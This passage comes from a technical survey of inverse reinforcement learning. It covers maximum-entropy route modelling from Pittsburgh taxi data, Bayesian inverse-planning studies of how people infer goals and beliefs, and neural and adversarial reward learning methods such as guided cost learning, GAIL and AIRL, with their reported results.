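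Whether two thirds is right depends on how different the routes are. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) considers two routes that differ only in a short stretch at the end. Most people would regard these as one route, so 25% for each of them and 50% for the third route looks more reasonable than a third for each. Econometricians have long known this problem as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a softmax over routes, the odds between two routes never depend on which other routes are available.

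Mai and colleagues give each state s its own parameter μ(s), learned from the data along with the reward. In the example, μ = 1 at the split gives the usual log-sum and equal thirds, while μ close to 0 gives the ordinary maximum and 50%, 25% and 25%. The pattern described as a bias in the 2008 paper is therefore one end of the range that the model can learn. On 1,832 taxi trips over a network of 7,288 road links, the generalized model's predicted routes covered an average of 89.3% of the links in a test trip, compared with 87.6% for standard causal entropy. The improvement is small, but the likelihood of the test trips also increased.

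### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues developed the 2008 method to model drivers' routes. They collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. After matching the data to roads, they split it into about 13,000 trips and dropped roughly 30% that were too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the others.

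The road network had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each possible move between segments. Each action had a certain outcome, so the problem with gambles did not arise. The 22 features counted the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. Each destination defined a separate MDP, but all trips shared one set of weights. The model included only reasonably good paths, to save time and limit circling.

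Each model received the start and end of a test trip and predicted the route between them.

| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log probability of the driver's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Softmax over optimal Q-values, likeliest route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
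| Softmax over optimal Q-values, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy was best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning drivers' preferences at all, since the softmax model with label bias was only about one percentage point behind on shared distance. The gap in log probability is more impressive, because it means the maximum entropy model typically gave the driver's actual route almost three times as much probability as the softmax model did. But the paper does not say whether the softmax model was also limited to reasonably good paths, which would affect this comparison. Even the maximum entropy model got close to the driver's route on only about half of the trips, and its features left out traffic, weather and time of day.

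A model with probabilities can also guess where a driver is going. For a driver who has gone from A to B so far, Bayes' theorem gives

P(destination | A to B) ∝ P(destination) · Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination),

where each Z is the total weight of the paths between two places. Heading west lowers the ratio for destinations in the east, because few good routes to them begin that way. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), used the same data to predict the next turn as well. The taxi study was the largest application of IRL when it appeared, a place that Rawat and Rust now give to Google Maps.

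### What the worst-case argument guarantees

It's not obvious why a driver's choices should have maximum entropy. The 2010 paper's main defense is that assuming so protects a predictor against the worst case. Suppose the predictor's loss is −log p when an event to which it gave probability p occurs, and an opponent picks the driver's true behavior from everything that matches the observed averages. Predicting with the maximum causal entropy policy then gives the smallest worst-case expected loss.

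For example, when only the average of 11.8 minutes is known, a predictor that gives A, B and C probabilities of 62.2%, 23.4% and 14.4% has an expected loss of 0.914. The loss is the same whether the truth is 55% A and 45% B, 70% A and 30% C, or any other mixture with that average. A predictor that uses 55% A and 45% B has a lower expected loss if that is correct, but an infinite loss if the driver ever takes C.

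This guarantee holds even if the driver has no reward at all. But it assumes that the averages are accurate, and ten trips give only rough estimates. Allowing each average to be off by a small amount adds an L1 penalty on the weights, as in Ng and Russell's linear program. The guarantee also applies only to the conditions in which the averages were measured. After roadworks on A, nobody knows the new averages, so there is nothing to match. Keeping the old weights then assumes that the driver really does trade minutes against tolls in this way. The worst-case argument doesn't support that assumption, but the taxi study provides some support, because its weights carried over to new trips.

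When people make systematic errors, the fitted weights no longer reflect their preferences. Suppose the driver wrongly believes that B takes 16 minutes instead of 14, and otherwise follows softmax choice. The same ten trips then imply a weight of −1.10 per toll, so avoiding a toll is worth 3.7 minutes to this driver, rather than the 1.7 minutes the model inferred. The model still predicts the driver's present habits perfectly. But if a navigation app corrects the driver's belief, B's share will rise from 30% to 44%, while the model will predict no change because it already used the correct travel time. Later methods try to model such mistakes explicitly, which requires knowing something about them.

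### Known dynamics and a list of states

Both versions need the transition probabilities, and both passes visit every state, so the method can handle a road map but not a robot arm with continuous joint angles. *A Survey of Maximum Entropy-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the classical method as limited to linear rewards and small, discrete problems with known dynamics.

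Later methods used sampling and neural networks to remove these limits. However, Gleave and Toyer point out that two of the best-known successors, guided cost learning and adversarial IRL, rely on deterministic dynamics for their main theoretical results. Guided cost learning returns to the 2008 distribution over paths, so when actions have random outcomes, its theory has the same flaw that causal entropy had fixed.

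## Inverse planning as a model of how people read goals, from 2009

People do an informal version of IRL whenever they watch someone. If a commuter stops on the platform, pats their pockets and hurries back up the stairs, an onlooker will probably guess that they forgot something. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that people make such guesses by assuming that others plan sensibly and then reasoning backward from the actions to the goal. The same group tested the idea against people's judgments in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). By Bayes' theorem,

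P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) · P(goal | environment).

The first factor on the right comes from softmax choice over the penalties for moving, so someone with a given goal usually, but not always, takes an efficient path to it. Bayesian IRL uses almost the same formula as a tool for analysts, whereas inverse planning treats the formula as a hypothesis about how ordinary onlookers infer goals and tests it against their guesses.

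Suppose someone enters a room with a wall across the middle and two possible goals, A and B, on the far side. They can go around the end of the wall or through a gap in it.

| Goal | Steps going around | Steps through the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 13 |
| B | 14 | 11 |

If we treat the route as a single choice with β = 1, a person heading for A goes around 73% of the time and a person heading for B only 5% of the time. An onlooker who starts with even odds and sees the person go around should favor A by about 15 to 1. Without the gap, which offers a shorter way to B, everyone would have to go around, and the same path would leave the odds even.

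### Aliens in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people animations of a dot moving through rooms like this one, on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. They told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 clips that stopped partway and rated how likely each goal was. In the second, 16 people saw longer paths and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien complete one or more journeys, then judged which of two paths it would take from a new starting point.

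Baker and colleagues compared these judgments with four models of what an onlooker might assume. The table shows the correlations, computed on clips that were not used to fit the models.

| Assumption about the alien | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change along the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may have a subgoal on the way to its final goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
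| Its goal is whatever it last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal model works poorly when an alien seems to change its mind. Suppose the person in the earlier example goes around the wall and then turns toward B, and that this turn is 20 times as likely from someone who now wants B. If goals never change, the two pieces of evidence nearly cancel, and the probability of B is 57%. If the person had a one-in-four chance of switching goals before the turn, the probability is 89%. People who watched similar clips quickly switched their judgments to B.

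Allowing for changing goals did not help explain viewers' judgments in the third experiment, where some aliens passed through the same out-of-the-way spot from several starting points. A person who always goes home via the same corner, whether from work or from the dentist, probably has a reason to go there. Viewers made the same inference about the alien and expected it to visit the spot again. The changing-goal model instead treats each detour as an arbitrary change of goal and predicts more such changes.

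The last row of the table is a simple heuristic that uses only the latest move and needs no planning. In the first experiment, it did almost as well as the best model. The two made similar predictions for most clips because the last move pointed toward the goal that the whole path supported. They differed in rooms with a gap in the wall, at moments when the latest move fitted A and B equally well. If the alien had earlier gone around the wall, viewers still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic predicted about equal ratings. So people do use the earlier path, but the evidence for this comes from only a small set of clips. The heuristic's poor score in the third experiment is weaker evidence, because it was not designed to predict future paths and had to be extended to do so.

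The model that best predicted viewers' judgments also differed between experiments, which is a little awkward. Baker and colleagues checked how well each model explained the aliens' paths, without using people's judgments. Changing goals explained the paths best in the first two experiments and subgoals did in the third, and these were the same models that best predicted the judgments. Viewers may therefore have settled on whichever kind of goal best explained what they were watching. This is a reasonable answer, though the researchers had written all four candidates by hand.

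### Wanting a truck that isn't there

The maze aliens could see the whole room, but people often act on false beliefs, like the driver who thinks route B takes 16 minutes. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied how onlookers infer beliefs and desires together.

In one scenario, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. There are only two parking spots for the three trucks. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find that truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

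The model uses a partially observable MDP, in which the person sees only part of the state and has beliefs about the rest. For a single step, with S the situation, P what the person sees, B₀ and B₁ their beliefs before and after seeing it, D their desires and A their action,

P(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) · P(B₁ | P, B₀) · P(P | S) · P(B₀, D, S).

The right-hand side, read from the end, describes how the student starts with beliefs and desires, sees what is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs, and chooses an action by softmax, with a small penalty for every step.

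His turning back is so informative because it comes just after a known change in his beliefs. No such change occurs during the driver's ten trips.

Sixteen people rated desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people had to work out where three hidden food carts were from the path of someone who could see them. The correlations with people's judgments were:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
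|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The person always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion-cue model predicted people's ratings of beliefs as well as the full model did, partly because it is a regression with ten weights fitted to people's ratings and its belief predictions mostly fell into two clusters. For the second experiment, Baker and colleagues had to fit 48 new weights for the cue model, and it still did much worse than the full model, which used the same principles as before.

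The 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks, because the scenarios fall into seven basic stories, such as "checks the far spot and comes back," and once the story was known, the model's finer predictions about desires explained essentially nothing more. The analysis also left out five scenarios that made no sense for a rational person, which would have been a harder test of the assumption that onlookers expect rationality.

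### Rewards minus costs

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The naïve utility calculus*, argued that much of this reasoning rests, perhaps from infancy, on the single assumption that people choose the plan with the highest utility, defined as reward R minus cost C. In their formal version, an onlooker expects people to choose among plans by a softmax over utility, and uses Bayes' theorem to infer both R and C from their actions.

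How much an action reveals about what someone wants then depends on how much effort it takes. Someone who climbs a tall shelf for an orange must want it quite a lot, while someone who takes one within reach may hardly care. Declining an orange within reach suggests that its reward is low for that person, but declining to climb for one reveals little about how much they want it.

Five-year-olds seem to understand this. In one experiment, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but chose cookies when those were closer. Counting choices gives a tie. If the longer trip costs c more, though, the two choices together imply

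0 < R(crackers) − R(cookies) < c,

and the children duly said that the puppet preferred crackers. In another experiment, one puppet preferred crackers and a second liked both treats equally. With the cookies on a low box and the crackers on a high one, both puppets took cookies. Asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers. The other puppet had no reason to climb anyway.

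Younger children make related judgments. Four-year-olds watched two puppets choose the same unfamiliar fruit. When one puppet then said "yuck," the children judged that it had never tried the fruit before. Two-year-olds watched one puppet make a toy play music on the first try and another succeed only after several. When both refused to help a parent with the toy, the children thought the less skilled puppet was nicer, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort.

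These results show that children take costs into account, but a choice between two puppets can't show that they follow Bayes' theorem. The evidence from infants is weaker. Infants look longer when an agent that has been hopping over a barrier keeps hopping after the barrier is gone, but this could mean either that they understand effort or just that they expect short paths. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues wrote in 2016 that experiments separating path length, time and energy were still needed, and Liu and Spelke (2017) also treated the origins of the ability as an open question.

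### Onlookers who expect poor planning

All these models assume that people know the best plan for each goal and merely slip now and then. Real failures often look different. A person in a maze of locked doors might use their only key on the nearest door and find, too late, that they needed it for another. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the mistakes into the planning. Their model person behaves as follows:

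1. Draw a random limit on how many states to consider.
2. Search toward the goal up to that limit, usually exploring states with a low value of f = (cost so far) + (estimated distance left), and settle on a partial plan.
3. Follow the plan until it runs out or something unexpected happens, then search again.

The inference method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the observed person has gone beyond its end, and drops guesses that no longer match what the person does. SIPS therefore avoids running the full inner loop for every possible goal, which also makes it a more plausible account of what an onlooker could do in real time.

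In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths through mazes with keys and gems, six of them flawed or failed, and said which gem the agent wanted. Their judgments correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of a Bayesian IRL baseline that used softmax actions. The sample was very small, but the reason for the difference is clear enough from one maze, where the agent picked up a key and then turned back for a second key that only the route to the blue gem required. People and SIPS then switched their guess to the blue gem, while the baseline stayed with the yellow one because softmax choice makes undoing a move a fairly ordinary mistake.

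Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also checked the inferences against the true goals. The largest problem was a simulated cyberattack with 20 possible goals and about 10³⁰ states. Three quarters of the way through an attack, SIPS ranked the right goal first 87% of the time and took an average of 28 seconds per step. The baseline did so 5% of the time, no better than chance, and took 1,069 seconds. When the group supplied the baseline in advance with the states that would come up, it reached 100%, so its earlier failure was in planning, not inference. The baseline also beat SIPS, by 92% to 67%, on a taxi problem with only 125 states. The flawed paths in these tests came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes, which favors SIPS. On paths produced by five people, SIPS was right 79% of the time in the key mazes and 73% of the time in a block-stacking task.

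### Work in 2026

Most studies of this kind tune β to the same judgments the model is meant to predict. In the 2009 experiments, for instance, the best value for the changing-goal model fell from 2 to 0.5 between the first task and the second. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), which uses SIPS in a model of when people learn by watching others, instead sets all parameters beforehand and keeps them the same across four experiments.

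*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) applied inverse planning to building with blocks instead of mazes. Sixty people saw an action and guessed which of two structures the builder intended, or, in a second set of trials, inferred actions. The model's correlation with their answers was 0.88, significantly higher than that of a heuristic or a standard robot planner. Many trials repeated an arrangement in different colors, so the result depends on only 17 distinct arrangements. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends the approach to social relationships.

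A language model can also replace the planner. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot building something with a person uses a language model to predict what the person would plausibly do under each candidate goal, then compares the predictions with what the person did. This avoids computing an optimal policy for every goal. But the robot still chooses from a given set of candidates, and as with the driver's trips to the school, Bayes' theorem can't recover a goal missing from that set. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledged the same limit in their own method, since the goals people pursue are practically endless.

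### Are the onlookers right?

The model's correlation of 0.97 with onlookers' guesses doesn't establish that it can identify what a person actually wants, because the onlookers could all be wrong in the same way. In the maze study, there was no real goal to check the guesses against, because the experimenters had drawn the alien's paths.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say their theory describes how people think others choose, and they note that utility theory often fails to predict real economic behavior. They compare this way of thinking to intuitive physics, which is wrong in general but good enough for catching a ball. Baker and colleagues add that walking to food is an ancient problem that people may well solve efficiently, so onlookers' inferences about it could be accurate. In other situations, people may credit each other with too much rationality, which would explain why experiments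 that show irrational choices seem so surprising.

The models also don't specify how the mind reaches its answers. People might apply a theory of rational action, or they might imagine having each goal and ask what they would do. The 2009 results fit both explanations. To help tell them apart, Baker and colleagues suggested measuring how onlookers plan in a maze and testing whether those plans, including the errors, predict how they interpret others. A quick heuristic could also be part of the mechanism if it usually gives the same answers as the full calculation.

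The difference between the goals people have and the goals others attribute to them matters a great deal for a program meant to help people. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues give the example of someone who fails to help when helping would have been easy. Onlookers tend to conclude that the person didn't care, but the person may have meant to help and planned badly. A program that matched human judgment perfectly would make the same mistake.

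## Neural network rewards and adversarial training, 2011 to 2018

Inverse planning needs someone to list the possible goals, and most earlier IRL methods need someone to list the features. Suppose the driver doesn't mind a longer trip if it ends before nine o'clock, but minds every minute after that. No single weight per minute can express this, so someone has to spot the pattern and add "minutes after nine" as a feature. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, mention a table tennis study with features as specific as the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow.

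### Smooth rewards

Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the weighted sum with a function that can bend. A Gaussian process treats the unknown rewards as jointly normal random variables, with a higher correlation between states that have similar features. Leaving out a small noise term, the covariance between the rewards at feature lists f and f′ is

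k(f, f′) = b exp(−½ Σ λₖ(fₖ − f′ₖ)²).

The number λₖ measures how much feature k affects the reward. If it is zero, two states that differ only in that feature have the same reward. The method learns these numbers from the demonstrations, with a prior that favors small values, so they tend toward zero for irrelevant features.

To save computation, Levine and colleagues learn rewards u only at a limited set of points, usually the feature values of demonstrated states. The rewards r everywhere else follow from

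r = K_ruᵀ K_uu⁻¹ u,

where K_uu contains the covariances among the chosen points and K_ru those between the chosen points and all states. Suppose there is one feature, b and λ are both 1, and the learned rewards are 1 at feature value 0 and −1 at feature value 2. The formula then gives 0.65 at 0.5, zero at 1 and almost exactly zero at 6. Far from the chosen points, the estimate falls back to zero. Training maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations plus the log probability of u, λ and b under the Gaussian process.

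### Continuous control

Flexible rewards don't remove the inner loop, which is hopeless for a robot arm with continuous joint angles. The obstacle is Z, the total weight of all possible paths, also called the partition function. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoided computing it by looking only at paths close to the demonstration. Let u now be the whole sequence of demonstrated actions, with d numbers in it, and r(u) its total reward. They approximate r near u by a quadratic with gradient g and matrix of second derivatives H, which turns Z into an integral with a known answer:

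log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

A reward scores well if the demonstration lies near a peak (small g) and the peak is steep (strongly negative H). Suppose a driver steers 2 degrees away from the ideal angle in a bend, and the reward is −w times the squared deviation. The formula becomes −4w + ½ log 2w plus a constant, which is highest at w = 1/8. For a driver who is only 1 degree off, the best w is 1/2, because more precise steering suggests that precision matters more.

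The demonstrated path only has to be better than small variations on it. A driver who takes every bend well on a needlessly long route still provides good data about bends. But the only evidence about tolls is in the choice between routes, and the method does not compare the chosen route with others, so the ten trips would provide no information about tolls.

The method also assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. Its running time grows with the cube of the path length, or linearly if the dynamics are linearized around the path. Levine and Koltun tested it on simulated robot arms, navigation on a plane and human driving in a simulator. Representing the reward as a weighted sum of features required fewer examples when good features were available, while a Gaussian process could work with much cruder features.

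### The maximum entropy gradient in a neural network

A neural network can represent rewards that change abruptly, and its running time at a new state doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the maximum entropy method needs only the chain rule to train one. For network weights θ, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

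Σ (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) · ∂r(s)/∂θ,

summed over states. The first factor is the demonstrator's visits to a state minus the visits that the current reward predicts. The second is the effect of each network weight on that state's reward, which standard backpropagation supplies.

In the driver example, an untrained network that gives all three routes the same reward predicts that the driver takes each route on a third of the trips. The first factor is then +0.27 for A, −0.03 for B and −0.23 for C. Backpropagation uses these numbers to adjust the network, mainly raising the reward for A and lowering it for C.

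Wulfmeier and colleagues ran two main tests on grids, with demonstrators that acted at random 30% of the time. In one, Objectworld, a cell has a positive reward if it is within three cells of one color and two of another, a negative reward if it meets only the first condition, and zero otherwise. A weighted sum captured this rule poorly. The Gaussian process did well with few demonstrations, and the neural network caught up as demonstrations increased.

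Binaryworld is harder. Every cell is red or blue, and the reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in a neighborhood are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Changing one cell can therefore flip the reward from positive to negative. A Gaussian process assumes that similar neighborhoods have similar rewards, so its estimates were too smooth. The neural network recovered the pattern accurately. With extra layers and more demonstrations, it could also work from the raw map instead of prepared features. But each training step still required solving the whole planning problem, with known dynamics and a list of states.

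### Guided cost learning

Finn and colleagues combined a neural network with a way to estimate Z by sampling, so that a real robot could learn without a model of its dynamics. Their network outputs a cost c(τ) for a trajectory τ, with exp(−c(τ)) as the trajectory's weight. If q(τ) is the probability density from which the samples come, then

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

for M samples. Dividing by q corrects for sampling some trajectories more often than others, a technique called importance sampling.

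Suppose the weights of routes A, B and C are 6, 3 and 1, so their sum Z is 10. A sampler that picks each route a third of the time gives an estimate of 18, 9 or 3 from a single sample. These average to 10, but a single one can be far off. A sampler that picks the routes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time gets exactly 10 every time. One that never picks B gets 7 on average, however many samples it takes. The ideal sampler picks trajectories in proportion to exp(−c), as the maximum entropy demonstrator does under that cost.

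Nobody knows the cost in advance, so guided cost learning improves the sampler and the cost together:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and add the new trajectories to the sample set.
2. Update the cost network, using all the samples so far to estimate Z.
3. Improve the policy a little under the new cost, with a bonus for entropy, and repeat.

This replaces the full inner loop with one small policy improvement per round. The policy step fits simple linear dynamics to the recent trajectories and limits how much the policy can change. Finn and colleagues also add demonstrations to each small batch of samples. Otherwise, the network can keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations without the estimate of Z reflecting the change.

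A flexible network can fit a few dozen demonstrations in many useless ways, so the method adds two penalties. One discourages sudden changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a trajectory. The other, for tasks with a clear end point, discourages upward jumps in the cost during a demonstration.

The robot tests used a PR2, a two-armed research robot. One task was to slide a plate gently into a slot of a dish rack, and the other was to pour almonds from one cup into another, which the robot located with a camera. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm by hand. The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, also samples trajectories but does not adapt its sampler.

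| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: policy trained along with the cost | Guided cost learning: new policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The group's hand-written cost for the dish task had produced an overly aggressive motion that cracked a plate. A simpler learned cost, quadratic in the robot's state, never succeeded at pouring, so the neural network was important for that task.

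The drop from 84.7% to 34% is a problem for anyone who wants the reward itself. The learned cost was accurate mainly near the trajectories the robot had tried, and it often gave the wrong training signal to a new policy that started elsewhere. Finn and colleagues suggest that for hard tasks one can keep the policy and discard the cost. The robot still works, but this loses the main advantage of IRL over imitation.

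### Imitation without a reward

Ho and Ermon (2016) took that idea further in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. If people run IRL only to get a policy, learning a cost function first is indirect and takes a lot of computation. Ho and Ermon therefore worked out which policy the process eventually produces and looked for a way to learn it directly.

They start from maximum causal entropy IRL with any cost function allowed and a penalty ψ(c) on the cost. IRL picks the cost that maximizes

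−ψ(c) + min over π of (E_π[c] − H(π)) − E_E[c],

where H is causal entropy and E_E is the average over the expert's behavior. The chosen cost makes the expert look cheap and every alternative look expensive. In terms of occupancy measures, the two expectations combine into Σ(ρ_π − ρ_E)c.

A minimax theorem, as in Syed and Schapire's game, allows the policy to be chosen first and the cost second. For a given policy, the highest value of Σ(ρ_π − ρ_E)c − ψ(c) over all costs depends only on the gap between the occupancy measures. Call it ψ\*(ρ_π − ρ_E). IRL followed by reinforcement learning therefore returns the policy that minimizes

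ψ\*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π).

The procedure amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure, and the penalty on costs determines how to measure the mismatch. Without a penalty, the match must be exact, because some cost could magnify any gap without limit. An exact match is useless with limited data, since it would forbid every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations. If costs must be weighted sums of features, with a limit on the length of the weight vector, the mismatch ψ\* is the distance between feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1 instead gives Syed and Schapire's game.

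Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that allows any negative cost and leads to

ψ\* = max over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))].

Here D is a classifier, called the discriminator, that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the expert. Apart from a constant, this maximum is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only if the two occupancy measures are identical. Generative adversarial networks use the same formula to train one network to produce images and another to distinguish them from real ones. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) repeatedly collects data with the current policy, improves the discriminator, and adjusts the policy with log D as its cost.

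GAIL doesn't need features, a list of states or a model of the dynamics, but it must act in the environment. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine control tasks, mostly simulated bodies learning to move. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table shows average scores for the smallest number of demonstrations tried on each task.

| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioral cloning | Feature matching | Syed and Schapire's game | GAIL | Expert |
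|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

The humanoid has 376 observed variables and 17 joint controls, far more than earlier IRL methods could handle. GAIL matched the expert on this task, while cloning stayed below 60% of the expert's score even with 240 demonstrations. GAIL needed 75 million state-action pairs of practice to do this. In general, it needed about as much practice as training the expert on the true reward had taken. GAIL therefore reduces the need for demonstrations, which are expensive when they come from people, but it requires a simulator or a robot that can practice for a very long time.

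Rawat and Rust offer a statistical reason why the discriminator works so well. They describe a result by Kaji and colleagues (2023) that when the same kind of classifier is used to fit economic models, the classifier picks out and weights the averages that are most informative to match, given enough data. Abbeel and Ng had to choose those averages by hand.

### Why the discriminator is not a reward

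Suppose a learner takes routes A, B and C a third of the time each, while the driver takes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The best discriminator gives a trip on A a 36% chance of coming from the learner, a trip on B 53% and a trip on C 77%. The costs, log D, are −1.03, −0.64 and −0.26, so the learner shifts toward A, which has the lowest cost. Once its shares match the driver's, the discriminator outputs 50% for every route and all the costs are equal. A new learner trained on that final discriminator would get no signal favoring A over C.

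Saving an earlier discriminator doesn't help, because it describes how the driver differed from one half-trained learner. It also depends on the old dynamics, which help determine how often each state occurs.

### Splitting the reward from the value

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a usable reward is left at the end. Their method, AIRL, builds on a proposal by Finn and colleagues to insert the learner's own policy into the discriminator's formula:

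D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where D is now the probability that the data came from the expert. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s), or f plus an entropy bonus. When the learner matches the expert, D is again one half everywhere, but f is not constant. It has to equal log π(a | s), the log of the expert's own choice probabilities.

That is still not a good reward. As the econometricians knew, log π fits any behavior. For the driver, it gives −0.51 for A, −1.20 for B and −2.30 for C. If roadworks add eight minutes to A, those values don't change, and a program that uses them still sends most trips along A. In a softmax model, log π is an action's advantage (its Q-value minus the state's value), so it depends on the old dynamics.

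AIRL therefore splits f into two networks, g and h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The last two terms are potential shaping. h is meant to absorb the long-term value of each state, leaving only the immediate reward in g.

Fu and colleagues proved that this works, up to a constant, if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward r depends only on the state, and training reaches the optimum. The advantage is then r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), so

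g(s) − r(s) + V(s) − h(s) = γ(V(s′) − h(s′)).

The left side depends only on s, so V − h must be the same for every state that can follow s. If enough states share successors, these equalities link all the states, so V − h is constant and g equals r plus a constant.

The condition about shared successors fails on a chessboard-like grid where every move leads to a neighboring square. Each move changes the square's color, so no chain of shared successors connects black squares to white ones. Lowering the reward on every black square by 1 and raising it on every white square by γ does not change the best behavior. But if a later version of the task allows waiting, a program with the altered reward has a false incentive to wait on white squares. Allowing waiting during the demonstrations removes the problem.

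### The moved wall and the disabled ant

In a small test with 16 states, AIRL recovered the true reward when g depended only on the state, and a policy trained on that reward was optimal under new dynamics. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered the advantage instead, and a policy trained on it did little better than chance under the new dynamics.

Fu and colleagues then tried transfer on two continuous tasks. In the first, a point had to go left around a wall to reach a goal in a maze. For the test, they changed the wall so that the point had to go right. AIRL with a state-only reward was the only method that reached the goal consistently. GAIL's policy, transferred unchanged, scored −29.9. The earlier version of the adversarial method, which evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps, scored about −41 and had not worked well even in the original maze.

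The second task used a simulated four-legged "ant" trained to run forward. For the test, its two front legs were shrunk and disabled, so it needed a new gait. A policy trained on AIRL's reward turned the body to face forward and crawled with the hind legs. It scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for GAIL's policy and about −44 for the whole-trajectory method, neither of which moved forward. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the recovered reward was good enough to produce a new gait but still far from complete. GAIL is also a weak baseline here, since it has no reward to retrain on and its policy can only repeat the old gait.

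On tasks without transfer, AIRL and GAIL did about equally well. Given 50 demonstrations, AIRL with an action-dependent reward scored 1,239 on the ant and 1,840 on Half-Cheetah, compared with 1,359 and 1,643 for GAIL. A state-only reward lowered AIRL's Half-Cheetah score to 892, so the restriction that makes transfer possible can worsen imitation.

### Where adversarial methods break down

Adversarial training is hard to keep stable because the reward changes as the policy learns. In the three-route example, the first discriminator gives A the highest reward. A learner that responds by always taking A overshoots, so the next discriminator gives B and C much higher rewards than A. The learner can keep swinging back and forth unless it moves in small steps, which is why both GAIL and AIRL use a training method that limits each change to the policy. Even so, with four demonstrations of a simple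 reaching task, GAIL averaged −67.2 with a standard deviation of 89.0, worse than both random actions (−43.2) and behavioral cloning (−11.0). Later methods avoid adversarial training altogether.

Random outcomes are a problem for AIRL even with perfect training. Suppose turning left usually leads to the bridge, turning right occasionally does, and the driver usually turns left. f has to equal the log probability of the turn, so it should be higher for a left turn than for a right turn, even when both lead to the bridge. But g and h depend only on the junction and the bridge, so f is the same for both turns, and no choice of g and h fits the data exactly.

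The state-only reward is often unrealistic too, because effort, fuel use and the prices people pay depend on their actions as well as the state. Rawat and Rust point out that the assumption rarely holds in economics. But if the reward g can depend on the action, a change in h can be offset by a change in g, and the split between present reward and future value is arbitrary again.

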